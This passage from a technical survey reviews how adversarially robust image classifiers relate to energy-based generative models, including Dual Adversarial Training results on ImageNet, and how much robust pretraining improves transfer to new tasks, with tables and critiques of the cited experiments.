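If the first class is correct, the loss is −2 + 2.17 = 0.17 before the shift and −5 + 5.17 = 0.17 after it. The same freedom to shift the scores lets their gradients change arbitrarily, and adversarial training does not remove it. Classification alone therefore does not determine a distribution over images. Explaining why robust classifiers generate images requires identifying which of the many equally good solutions training tends to find.

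### Joint energy-based models

Grathwohl and colleagues removed this freedom by training the energy directly. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) maximises log p(y | x) + log p(x), where the first term is ordinary classification. For the second, the gradient with respect to the weights θ is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x')\big]-\nabla_\theta E(x)$$

Each update lowers the energy of a real image x and raises the energy of images x′ drawn from the model's distribution. If that distribution matches the distribution of real images, the two effects cancel on average and training settles.

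Drawing x′ is the difficult step. Grathwohl and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly moves an image towards lower energy and adds a little random noise. Long runs with small steps would give correct samples, but each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training iteration, so they ran only 20 steps per update, with larger steps than the theory allows. To save time, they started from fresh noise only 5% of the time and otherwise continued from a store of 10,000 earlier samples.

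On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of test images correctly, with an Inception Score of 8.76 and an FID of 38.4. An ordinary network of the same type reached 95.8%. Most of the difference came from removing batch normalization, a common layer that rescales activations using the current batch's average and variance. Removing it raised the error from 4.2% to 6.4% on its own. JEM used no adversarial training but resisted attacks better than a standard classifier, though not as well as an adversarially trained one. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that JEM's accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 was 40.5%, against 75.73% for adversarial training.

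Grathwohl and colleagues report that their training runs "regularly diverged" and had to be restarted with lower learning rates or more regularization. The gradient compares the energy of real images with that of samples, and nothing limits how far apart the two can move. With a perfect sampler, any region that became too probable would soon supply samples, and the next updates would raise its energy again. Twenty sampling steps may never reach such a region, so the energies can drift until the numbers overflow. Because Z is unknown, researchers also cannot compute the likelihood to check whether training is going well, and can only look at samples from the same imperfect procedure.

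### How adversarial training shapes the energy

Adversarial training was already stable, and several groups asked whether it has some of the same effects as training an energy-based model. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) tracked the energies during 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Each attack raised the joint energy E(x, y) of an image with its true label, and the next weight update lowered it again at the attacked point. Over time, this should make the energy low and flat around the real images.

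Their plots of the energy around one test image are consistent with this. The standard classifier's energy was high and changed sharply near the image, and it was lowest some distance away. Gradient steps towards low energy would therefore lead away from real images. The robust classifier's energy was lower and smoother, although its lowest point was still not at the image.

If this account is right, any training on raised-energy neighbours should help, even if the neighbours come from random noise. Random noise raises the energy less efficiently than an attack, so it would have to be large. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on images with noise at strengths of 8/255, 16/255 and 24/255. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on clean images, but only the one trained with the strongest noise generated recognisable cars, birds and ships. Like Kaur and colleagues' results with randomized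 smoothing, this shows that classifiers can gain generative ability without training on adversarial examples.

*A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes the stronger claim that adversarial training is a biased form of the maximum-likelihood training used for JEM. The argument has two parts, one for each half of an adversarial training step.

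The attack serves as the sampler. A PGD step on the loss moves the image along −∇E(x) + ∇E(x, y). The first term lowers the marginal energy, as an SGLD step does. The second, which SGLD lacks, pushes the image away from its label. PGD also starts from a real image instead of noise and stays within ε of it.

The weight update plays the part of the likelihood gradient. Let x̂ be the attacked image and ŷ a label drawn from the network's own predictions for it. Wang and colleagues add and subtract the score of the attacked image with the true label y:

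$$\nabla_\theta f(x)[y]-\nabla_\theta f(\hat x)[\hat y]=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta f(x)[y]-\nabla_\theta f(\hat x)[y]}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\nabla_\theta f(\hat x)[y]-\nabla_\theta f(\hat x)[\hat y]}_{\text{contrast}}$$

The contrast term, averaged over ŷ, equals the gradient of log p(y | x̂), which is the usual adversarial training update. Replacing the attacked images with real ones gives the standard training update. The proposed explanation for why a standard classifier generates poorly is that its training never includes images outside the data.

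However, ordinary adversarial training omits the consistency term, the only part that compares scores between two different images. The contrast term compares scores for the same image, so adding a constant to all of them does not change it. Wang and colleagues note that a variant called TRADES restores some consistency by penalising differences between the predictions for x and x̂. But the predictions can be equal even if the scores for x and x̂ differ by the same constant for every class, so TRADES does not determine the energy either. Adversarial training therefore contains part of JEM's objective, but not the part that would train the network to estimate how probable an image is.

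The two accounts seem to conflict because they concern different labels. Zhu and colleagues describe training as lowering the energy of adversarial examples, while a likelihood update should raise the energy of samples. Suppose a two-class network gives an attacked image a probability of 0.3 for the true class and 0.7 for the other. If training could adjust the scores directly, one step would raise the true class's score and lower the other by the same amount. The joint energy would fall for the true label and rise for the wrong one. The marginal energy depends more on the larger score, so it would rise here, but it would fall if the probabilities were reversed. This may be why Zhu and colleagues saw the marginal energy of attacked images rise after some updates and fall after others, with no clear trend.

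Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) continued this work in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers Under the Lens of Energy-based Models*. As Yin and colleagues summarise it, an untargeted attack raises the joint energy but lowers the marginal energy, so the classifier's energy function assigns the attacked image a higher probability than the original. An energy-based model should assign it a lower one, and *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) lists adversarial samples among the low-density images that should have high energy. Mirza and colleagues also connected the marginal energy to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on training images but falls on test images. When this happens, the energies of clean and attacked images diverge. In the best robust models, the marginal energy stays smooth around real images.

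These accounts also led to better ways of generating images with an existing robust classifier. Santurkar and colleagues generate images by lowering the loss, which means following the gradient of E(x, y) − E(x) downwards. The −E(x) term pushes towards images with a high marginal energy. Zhu and colleagues dropped that term and got better-looking images. Wang and colleagues reversed its sign, which they report improved sample quality further.

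Changing the training as well had mixed results. Zhu and colleagues' Joint Energy Adversarial Training attacks the joint energy and adds JEM's likelihood term. It raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 from 7.50 to 8.80, but in Yin and colleagues' comparison its FID was 38.24, worse than the 28.41 of a purely robust classifier with a different architecture. The higher Inception Score is therefore weak evidence that the images became more like real ones overall.

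### Dual Adversarial Training

Yin and colleagues replaced JEM's unstable likelihood term with a second use of PGD. Their method, Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), adds two losses. One is the robust classification loss of ordinary adversarial training. The other treats the energy as a test of whether an image is real:

$$L_{\text{real}}=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[\log\sigma(-E(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\log\big(1-\sigma(-E(\tilde x))\big)\big]$$

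Here σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which turns any number into a probability. The images x̃ are contrastive samples, made by the network itself. A training step works as follows:

1. Attack a labelled training image within ε and compute the classification loss on the result.
2. Take an unrelated image, choose a class at random, and run up to T gradient steps that lower the joint energy for that class. Each step has a fixed length, and there is no limit on the total distance.
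3. Compute the energy of a clean training image and of the image from step 2, and from these the real-versus-contrastive loss.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

This resembles a GAN in which one network is both the generator and the discriminator. Its gradients are used to generate the contrastive images, and its energy is used to distinguish them from real ones. Any pattern that lowers the energy without looking real appears in the contrastive images, and the next updates raise its energy.

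Unlike the classification loss, this loss changes when all the scores shift by the same amount. In the earlier example, an energy of −2.17 means a 90% probability of being real, and −5.17 means 99.4%. Training is also more stable, because the gradient from a real image is proportional to one minus this probability, which is 0.10 in the first case and 0.006 in the second. Once a real image's energy is low enough, the gradient is too small to lower it much further, whereas JEM's gradient would keep the same strength.

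Choosing a class before taking the gradient steps also helps. Yin and colleagues found that training often diverged when the steps used the marginal energy, which doesn't depend on a chosen class. Grathwohl and colleagues had tried both methods with JEM. Choosing a class first gave more attractive samples but lower accuracy (91.2% against 92.9%), so they preferred the marginal energy.

The unrelated images for CIFAR come from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used 300,000 photographs from Open Images whose labels do not overlap with ImageNet's classes.

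Training has two stages because of batch normalization. The preprint *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the contrastive images keep changing, so the batch statistics drift and the energy function changes even when the weights do not. Stage 1 is therefore ordinary adversarial training with batch normalization active, and an existing robust model can take its place. Stage 2 freezes the batch statistics and trains with both losses. On ImageNet, stage 2 took between 0.39 and 1.09 passes through the data and added between 5% and 36% to the computation needed for adversarial training.

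Robust classification also keeps the energy's gradients small. When Yin and colleagues repeated stage 2 on ImageNet with a standard classification loss, the squared gradient of the class score grew by orders of magnitude, whereas it stayed bounded with the robust loss. Earlier work on energy-based models needed an explicit penalty to limit these gradients. Yin and colleagues also offer a proof that adversarial training limits them, but it relies on a result for losses that act directly on the scores. Cross-entropy doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score, so the measurement is better evidence than the proof. They report no divergence in five runs on each data set.

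### Image quality on ImageNet

To generate an image, DAT starts with a photograph from the unrelated set and follows the gradient of the joint energy for the desired class. The table shows results at 256 by 256 pixels, with robust accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of 3.0.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial only | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 | 286.2 |
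| ResNet-50 | DAT, T = 15 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 | 322.7 |
| ResNet-50 | DAT, T = 30 | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 | 319.3 |
| WRN-50-4 | Adversarial only | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 | 260.2 |
| WRN-50-4 | DAT, T = 30 | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 | 341.0 |
| WRN-50-4 | DAT, T = 65 | 58.78% | 40.74% | 4.94 | 358.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial only (ℓ∞) | 78.25% | 33.38% | 44.46 | 27.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | DAT, T = 110 | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 | 310.2 |

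WRN-50-4 is a much wider ResNet-50, and ConvNeXt-L is a more recent convolutional network. With ConvNeXt-L, DAT has an FID of 3.29, about the same as VAR-d16 (3.30), a dedicated generator from 2024 that predicts an image at successively finer scales. DAT also beats ADM-G (4.59), the classifier-guided diffusion model of Dhariwal and Nichol. It produces about five images per second on one MI300 accelerator, compared with about one for LDM-4-G, a diffusion model with an FID of 3.60.

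Larger and newer generators have considerably lower FIDs. A version of VAR-d30 with 2 billion parameters, ten times as many as ConvNeXt-L, reached 1.73. By August 2026, *Energy-Guided Flow Matching* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) had reported 1.45 for a generator that turns noise into pixels through progressively sharper images. ("Energy" here refers to how much fine detail an image contains, not to a probability.) DAT's FID is more than twice as high, so its main attraction is that the same network is also a robust classifier.

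The comparison with other generators is not quite even, because DAT starts from a real photograph with natural colours and textures, while the others start from noise. The photographs alone have an FID of 44.46, so most of the final quality comes from the gradient steps. With ConvNeXt-L, these steps can move an image up to 288 in ℓ2 distance (36 steps of length 8), compared with the 40 that Santurkar and colleagues allowed. Still, Yin and colleagues trained DAT from pure noise only on CIFAR-10, where FID rose from 7.57 to 11.98. They also chose the number of steps by a search and kept the stage 2 checkpoint with the best FID, which slightly favours their method.

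### What robustness alone contributes

Among the purely robust classifiers, higher clean accuracy did not lead to better generated images. From ResNet-50 to WRN-50-4 to ConvNeXt-L, clean accuracy rose from 64.91% to 78.25%, while FID worsened from 15.12 to 44.46.

The ConvNeXt-L figure needs care because that classifier was trained with ℓ∞ perturbations, whereas the other two used ℓ2. Its FID of 44.46 is also that of the untouched photographs, not of images the classifier made, because no number of generation steps tried gave a better result than zero.

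Comparing ResNet-50 with WRN-50-4 is fairer because both were trained with the same norm and bound. WRN-50-4 was about six points more accurate both on clean images and under attack, yet its FID was more than twice as high. Two networks cannot establish a general rule, but they show that a more robust classifier is not necessarily a better generator, as one would expect if the classification loss does not determine the energy.

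The gain in robust accuracy for ConvNeXt-L, from 33.38% to 56.40%, is also misleading, because stage 2 switched from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 training and the table reports ℓ2 attacks. When Yin and colleagues kept the ℓ∞ norm in both stages, accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 fell from 59.40% to 57.94%, clean accuracy fell from 78.25% to 76.58%, and FID improved to 4.11. Training with the extra loss for about one pass through the data therefore turned a classifier that could not improve on its starting photographs into a good generator. The ℓ∞ version produced grainy images with scattered bright pixels, a flaw that the small difference in FID from the ℓ2 version (4.11 against 3.29) hardly reflects.

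In an ablation on CIFAR-10, adding the real-versus-contrastive loss lowered FID from 33.04 to 15.35 with almost no change in clean or robust accuracy. Using milder image alterations for that loss than for classification lowered FID further, to 9.07. Classifiers need heavily altered training images to become robust, but a generator trained on those images learns to reproduce the alterations.

A classifier does not need to be robust to generate images. EGC, a hybrid based on a diffusion model, has 95.9% accuracy and an FID of 3.30 on CIFAR-10, better than DAT on both. On ImageNet, it reaches 78.90% accuracy with an FID of 6.05, but only 13.56% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training is therefore one way to combine classification and generation, and DAT stands out because its classifier is also robust.

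### More realistic counterfactuals

A classifier that generates better images should also produce better visual counterfactual explanations, since both come from the same gradients. Yin and colleagues changed training images towards another class within various ℓ2 limits, then measured the FID between the results and real images of that class. They compared DAT with RATIO, which trains a robust classifier to be unsure about unrelated images. RATIO needed a limit of 8 to reach an average confidence of 0.89 in the new class, with an FID of 43.18. DAT reached similar confidence at a limit of 4, with an FID of 25.53.

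Comparing the methods at equal confidence matters because a larger change can always make a classifier more certain. DAT's counterfactuals were smaller and more realistic. Unlike those of Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, they need no separate generator, but they explain only the DAT network.

### Accuracy and calibration

DAT trades accuracy for better images, and the number of steps T controls how much. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points at T = 15 and by 9.0 at T = 30. WRN-50-4 lost 12.5 points at T = 65. On CIFAR-100, improving FID from 23.59 to 9.53 lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and robust accuracy by 5. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the shared representation, which has to follow the distribution of real images closely as well as support classification. ConvNeXt-L lost only 2.5 points, so stronger networks may lose less accuracy, though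 it is the only such example.

Confidence also becomes less reliable on the harder data sets. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. For WRN-50-4 on ImageNet, this error rose from 2.66% to 20.20% at T = 30 and 34.74% at T = 65. On CIFAR-10, however, it fell from 3.39% to 1.73%.

The need for auxiliary images is a smaller drawback. With ResNet-50 at 224 by 224 pixels, 1,000 unrelated photographs gave almost the same FID as 300,000 (6.94 against 6.64), probably because random cropping makes many different images from each one. On CIFAR-10, training from noise needs no auxiliary images and keeps robust accuracy at about 75%, but it generates worse images.

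### Learning the support instead of the density

DAT's loss fixes the energy, but not to the value that a full probability model would have. Yin and colleagues analyse the ideal case, with unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and gradient steps that always find the lowest energy. The contrastive images then become impossible to tell apart from real ones, and the best answer for any real image is a probability of one half. This corresponds to an energy of exactly zero. With the energy fixed, the scores have to equal the logarithms of the class probabilities:

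$$E(x)=0\qquad\qquad f(x)[y]=\log p(y\mid x)$$

In the earlier example, the scores (2, 0, −1) would become about (−0.17, −2.17, −3.17). They give the same class probabilities as before, but their exponentials add up to one, so the energy is zero.

Every real image ends up with this same energy, whether it is a common or a rare kind of picture. The network learns the support of the data (which images can occur) but not the density (how often they occur), so it cannot estimate how probable an image is. A model of this kind could still generate varied images, because in practice the search stops after a few dozen steps and different starting photographs lead to different results. Yin and colleagues suggest that these short runs act like a sampler, but the energy does not determine how often each kind of image appears.

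DAT is not good at out-of-distribution detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike the training data, even though it is trained to recognise real images. A common measure of detection is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 0.5. The figures below use the network's highest class probability as the detector.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Adversarial only | DAT | RATIO |
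|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.876 | 0.871 | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.963 | 0.961 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 0.786 | 0.402 | 0.777 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | CIFAR-10 | 0.724 | 0.660 | – |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | Uniform noise | 0.868 | 0.690 | – |

DAT matches a purely robust classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs but does worse elsewhere, even though its training included unrelated images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, it assigns higher confidence to noise than to real photographs more often than not. Using the energy as the detector helps in some cases and hurts in others. For a CIFAR-10 network, it raises AUROC on noise from 0.892 to 0.9995 but lowers it on house numbers from 0.961 to 0.801.

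The theory allows for this weakness because it requires real images to have an energy of zero and all others an energy of zero or more, so an unfamiliar photograph can have the same energy as a real one. Training raises the energy only of images that the gradient steps reach, and those steps start from unrelated photographs but end at pictures of the trained classes. RATIO instead lowers the network's confidence on the unrelated images and on images close to them, which makes it better at detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10 but worse at generating images, with an FID of 21.96 against DAT's 9.12.

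## How much robust pretraining improves accuracy on new tasks

Transfer learning uses a robust classifier's representation, either frozen or as a starting point for fine-tuning, whereas image generation uses its gradients. Robust pretraining lowers ImageNet accuracy, which suggests that it would hurt transfer, since Kornblith and colleagues (2019) found that standard networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also transfer better.

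*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* covers four architectures: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide (WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4). The researchers trained each one in the standard way and adversarially at nine ℓ2 bounds from 0.01 to 5. They transferred the networks to 12 classification tasks and reported the best standard and best robust result for each task, averaged over ten trials.

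| Target data set | Frozen, standard | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
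| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |
| **Average of all 12** | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |
| **Average without CIFAR** | 68.0% | 70.7% | 85.5% | 86.0% |

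With frozen networks, robust features improved accuracy on all 12 tasks, by an average of 5.2 percentage points. More than half of this gain comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are far smaller than ImageNet's. Without them, the average gain is about 2.7 points. The gain is below 0.25 points on textures, flowers and pets.

Full fine-tuning reduced the gain to about 0.75 points over all 12 tasks, or 0.5 without CIFAR. The robust networks were ahead on nine tasks, level on Cars and slightly behind on Flowers and Pets. For both kinds of network, fine-tuning raised accuracy far more than choosing a robust network did.

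### How the choice of ε affects the result

The researchers chose the architecture, the learning rate and ε separately for each target data set. They used one set of random seeds to choose these settings and another to measure accuracy, so a single lucky run could not inflate the result. But the paper lists only a training set and a test set for each task. If the researchers chose the settings by test accuracy, the results would still be biased despite the new seeds, because the test images stayed the same.

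The search included nine robust networks for each architecture but only one standard network, so the best of up to 36 robust networks was compared with the best of four standard ones. The researchers also kept fixed the standard training settings that affect the features, such as training length and regularization strength.

The full results for frozen ResNet-50 networks show how strongly accuracy on new tasks depends on ε. The two right-hand columns are averages calculated from the paper's results for each data set.

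| ε (ℓ2) | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Other ten data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 75.80% | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| 0.01 | 75.68% | 71.1% | 67.7% |
| 0.05 | 75.59% | 73.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.1 | 74.78% | 75.5% | 67.6% |
| 0.5 | 73.16% | 82.6% | 67.2% |
| 1 | 70.43% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 62.83% | 87.1% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 56.13% | 86.2% | 58.1% |

The CIFAR gain is large and grows steadily up to ε = 3, so it cannot come from a lucky choice of ε. On the other ten data sets, choosing the best ε for each raises accuracy by about 1.4 points on average, and using the best single value for all ten (0.05) raises it by 0.6. At ε = 3, a typical bound for a network meant to resist attacks, accuracy falls by 5.5 points. The networks that transfer best to these ten tasks are therefore only slightly robust.

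The results for the widest network, WRN-50-4, are a further reason for doubt. Pretraining it with ε = 0.01 instead of standard training raised frozen-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.81% to 89.90%, and raised the average over the ten other tasks by 3.2 points. The same change altered accuracy by −0.1 points for ResNet-18, +0.5 for ResNet-50 and −1.1 for WRN-50-2. A perturbation of length 0.01, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, changes each value by less than a hundredth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Robustness to such tiny changes is unlikely to explain the jump. Some other difference between the two pretraining runs is a more likely cause, and repeating the transfer ten times would not reveal it.

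WRN-50-4 gives the best robust result on nearly every task. Without that architecture, the average gain on the ten tasks falls from about 2.6 points to 0.8. After full fine-tuning, WRN-50-4 with ε = 0.01 beat the standard version by an average of 0.75 points over all 12 tasks, as much as the entire gain in the main comparison. For ResNet-50, the difference was 0.02 points. The evidence for better transfer is strong for CIFAR but weak for most of the other data sets.

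### Source accuracy and network width

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* proposes that robustness and ImageNet accuracy each improve transfer when the other is held fixed. The best ε would then balance the gain from robustness against the loss of accuracy.

To test the first half of this claim, the researchers fixed ε at 3 and trained six other architectures, from the small MNASNet to DenseNet-161. These networks had ImageNet accuracies between 41.03% and 66.12%. The researchers fully fine-tuned each network and compared its ImageNet accuracy with its accuracy on the new task. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in accuracy among robust networks and 79% among standard ones. The relation also held on most of the other data sets, though on Caltech-101, Cars, Flowers and Pets it was weaker for robust networks than for standard ones.

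In the same experiment, without a search over ε, robust networks beat standard ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for all six architectures. On the other five data sets, they did worse in 29 of 30 comparisons. DenseNet-161's accuracy, for example, fell from 94.55% to 91.85% on Pets and from 86.22% to 84.35% on Caltech-256.

Robust networks also gained more from extra width. At ε = 3, average frozen-feature accuracy on the ten tasks other than CIFAR rose from 61.6% for ResNet-50 to 62.6% for WRN-50-2 and 63.9% for WRN-50-4. Standard networks of the same widths scored 67.2%, 67.8% and 66.8%. The researchers suggest that the advantage of robust training might grow with still wider networks.

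However, extra width also raised ImageNet accuracy much more for the robust networks (6.8 points from ResNet-50 to WRN-50-4, compared with 2.1 for the standard ones), so higher ImageNet accuracy might explain the better transfer. The decline at the largest width also depends on the one standard WRN-50-4 whose results look unusual.

### Detection, segmentation and texture

Object detection requires a network to draw a box around each object, and instance segmentation requires it to mark each object's pixels. Systems for both tasks usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers started from their ResNet-50 networks for detection on two data sets, PASCAL VOC and COCO, and for segmentation on COCO. In all three cases, the best robust network led to higher average precision (a score for finding the right objects and locating them accurately) than the standard one.

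The selection problem applies here too. For VOC, they compared one standard network with 12 robust ones. For COCO, they first tried every ε with a shorter training schedule, then ran full training from the best three. Their standard network was also a version of ResNet-50 known to perform worse than the original release in the detection software they used. The best robust networks beat the original release on two of the three tasks but trailed it by 0.07 points on COCO detection.

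Later work found that strong robustness is harmful for object detection and scene segmentation. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, fine-tuned four of the published ResNet-50 networks, with ε from 0.1 to 5, for these tasks on COCO and ADE20K respectively. Accuracy on clean images fell as ε rose.

Training on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of various artworks, also changes what a network learns. The repainting makes surface texture useless as a clue, so the network has to rely more on shape. Robust networks transferred better than these texture-invariant networks on every data set in the comparison, so removing the reliance on texture does not by itself give the same benefit.

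Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, found that adversarially robust networks also have some texture invariance. A robust ResNet-50 that had never seen stylised images classified 20.1% of them correctly, against 11.4% for a standard one. After fine-tuning on them, the figures were 64.2% and 36.1%. The two properties are still different, because training only on stylised images made a network easier to attack. Under a weak three-step attack on ordinary ImageNet images, its accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 34.7% for a network trained on the originals.

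### Small target data sets

The clearest evidence of a practical gain comes from tasks with few labelled images. Utrera and colleagues started from four ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet: one standard, and three trained adversarially with an ℓ2 bound of 3 and ℓ∞ bounds of 4/255 and 8/255. They transferred each to six data sets, using ten training set sizes from 100 images to the full set. They also varied how much of the network they updated, from only the final classifier to the last nine blocks of layers as well. With about 15 random seeds per setting, this gave 14,400 fine-tuned models.

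The table compares the standard network with the ℓ2 one after fine-tuning of the last three blocks. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Target data set | 400 images: standard | 400 images: robust | 3,200 images: standard | 3,200 images: robust | All images: standard | All images: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.84% | 71.65% | 83.77% | 87.56% | 95.36% | 95.86% |
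| CIFAR-100 | 18.57% | 21.74% | 51.46% | 56.91% | 78.49% | 79.24% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 37.30% | 61.97% | 74.31% | 85.55% | 95.33% | 96.02% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 78.80% | 82.09% | 87.97% | 89.43% | 94.51% | 94.72% |
| KMNIST | 52.45% | 71.65% | 81.42% | 89.68% | 98.07% | 98.35% |
| MNIST (digits) | 88.09% | 94.28% | 96.40% | 98.13% | 99.19% | 99.42% |

With 400 images, the robust network gained 24.7 points on house numbers and 19.2 on KMNIST. With the full training sets, all the gains were below one point, and each of those results comes from a single run.

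Utrera and colleagues conclude that robustness helps most on data sets that differ most from ImageNet. The standard network also had the most room to improve on some of these, so it is fairer to compare the share of errors removed than the gain in accuracy. With 400 images, robust pretraining removed 39% to 52% of the errors on the three sets of digits and characters, but only 4% to 16% on CIFAR and clothing. Their conclusion therefore holds for these six data sets.

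A single robust network is ahead on every data set in the table, so these results don't depend on choosing ε separately for each data set, as those of the larger comparison did. But the six data sets are unlike most photographs. Their images have very low resolution, and the other experiments also found large gains at low resolution. With all the training images, a network trained from scratch beat both pretrained networks on house numbers, KMNIST and MNIST, though all its layers were trained and only the last few layers of the pretrained networks were. Robust pretraining helped most where there was too little data to train from scratch.

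Fine-tuning was also faster with the robust network. With 3,200 images, it was more accurate than the standard network on all six data sets after both 11 and 21 passes through the data. A pass takes the same time for both networks, so this saves computation in fine-tuning. Robust pretraining takes much more computation than standard pretraining, but people who use a published robust network don't have to repeat it.

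Utrera and colleagues found that the ℓ2 network generally transferred better than either ℓ∞ network. With 3,200 house-number images, accuracy was 85.55% for the ℓ2 network, 81.57% for the ℓ∞ network at 4/255 and 84.40% for the ℓ∞ network at 8/255. Exceptions included KMNIST with 800 images, where the 8/255 network beat the ℓ2 network by one point.

The advantage may come from the size of the bounds rather than the norm. On a 224-by-224 colour image, an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 allows perturbations of ℓ2 length up to about 6.1, twice the ℓ2 network's bound. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, ℓ∞ training with a bound of 8/255 also raised ResNet-50's frozen-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.16% to 93.68%.

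Weaker forms of robust training also helped. Training with a single PGD step gave almost the same gains as training with 20, and training with random Gaussian noise of bounded length gave smaller gains. As with aligned gradients, some of the benefit does not require worst-case perturbations.

To find out what the transferred networks had learned, Utrera and colleagues used influence functions. These estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more in training:

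$$-\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{train}})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{test}})$$

A training image has a large influence on a test image if its gradient would move the weights in a direction that matters for that test image. For each CIFAR-10 test image, the most influential of the 3,200 training images belonged to the same class in 78.6% of cases for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. The robust network's most influential images also often looked more like the test image. For a blue car, for instance, the robust network's most influential image was another blue car, while the standard network's was a red truck.

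This 23.5-point gap is much larger than the accuracy difference of about four points, so the standard network's extra mistakes do not fully explain it. Utrera and colleagues regard the gap as a partial explanation of the better transfer. It shows that the robust network relies more on similar examples, but not that this reliance causes the higher accuracy. A representation that separates the classes better for some other reason could produce both.

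### Whether robustness itself transfers

All the transfer results so far measure accuracy on unaltered images. A robust starting point could also make the new classifier robust, but this depends heavily on how much of the network changes in fine-tuning. Utrera and colleagues cite Shafahi and colleagues (2020), who found that networks lose robustness as fine-tuning updates more layers.

Yamada and Otani studied robustness to ordinary image corruptions rather than attacks, including noise, blur and snow. They measured the share of its clean performance that a network loses on corrupted images, averaged over 15 types of corruption. Most of their networks got their robustness from data augmentation or architecture. With frozen layers, a ResNet-50 pretrained on heavily altered images lost 16.39% of its detection performance under noise, compared with 36.09% for a regular ResNet-50. With full fine-tuning,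 it remained more robust than the regular network on detection and segmentation, but on CIFAR-10 the regular network was the most robust of those tested.

Yamada and Otani then measured the same loss for the four adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet, the network with ε = 0.1 was the most robust to corruptions. After full fine-tuning for detection and segmentation, it had the largest relative loss of the four, and the networks with larger ε lost less. They conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help robustness transfer to new tasks.

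The evidence is less clear than this conclusion suggests. The order of the networks reversed on the new tasks, so robustness to corruptions on ImageNet did not predict robustness there. But among these four networks, those with more adversarial training had smaller relative losses. The networks with larger ε also started from lower clean accuracy, so a smaller relative loss does not mean that they performed better on corrupted images.

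Zhao and Bagchi (2025) report in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* that fine-tuning usually has to be adversarial too for the model to resist attacks. This makes fine-tuning much slower. They fine-tuned a Swin transformer, a vision transformer that processes images at several scales, on Caltech-256 for 40 epochs. Standard fine-tuning took 2.26 hours on an A100 GPU, and adversarial fine-tuning with seven PGD steps took 13.50 hours. Adversarially training only the final classifier still took 11.98 hours, because most of the time goes into computing the attacks.

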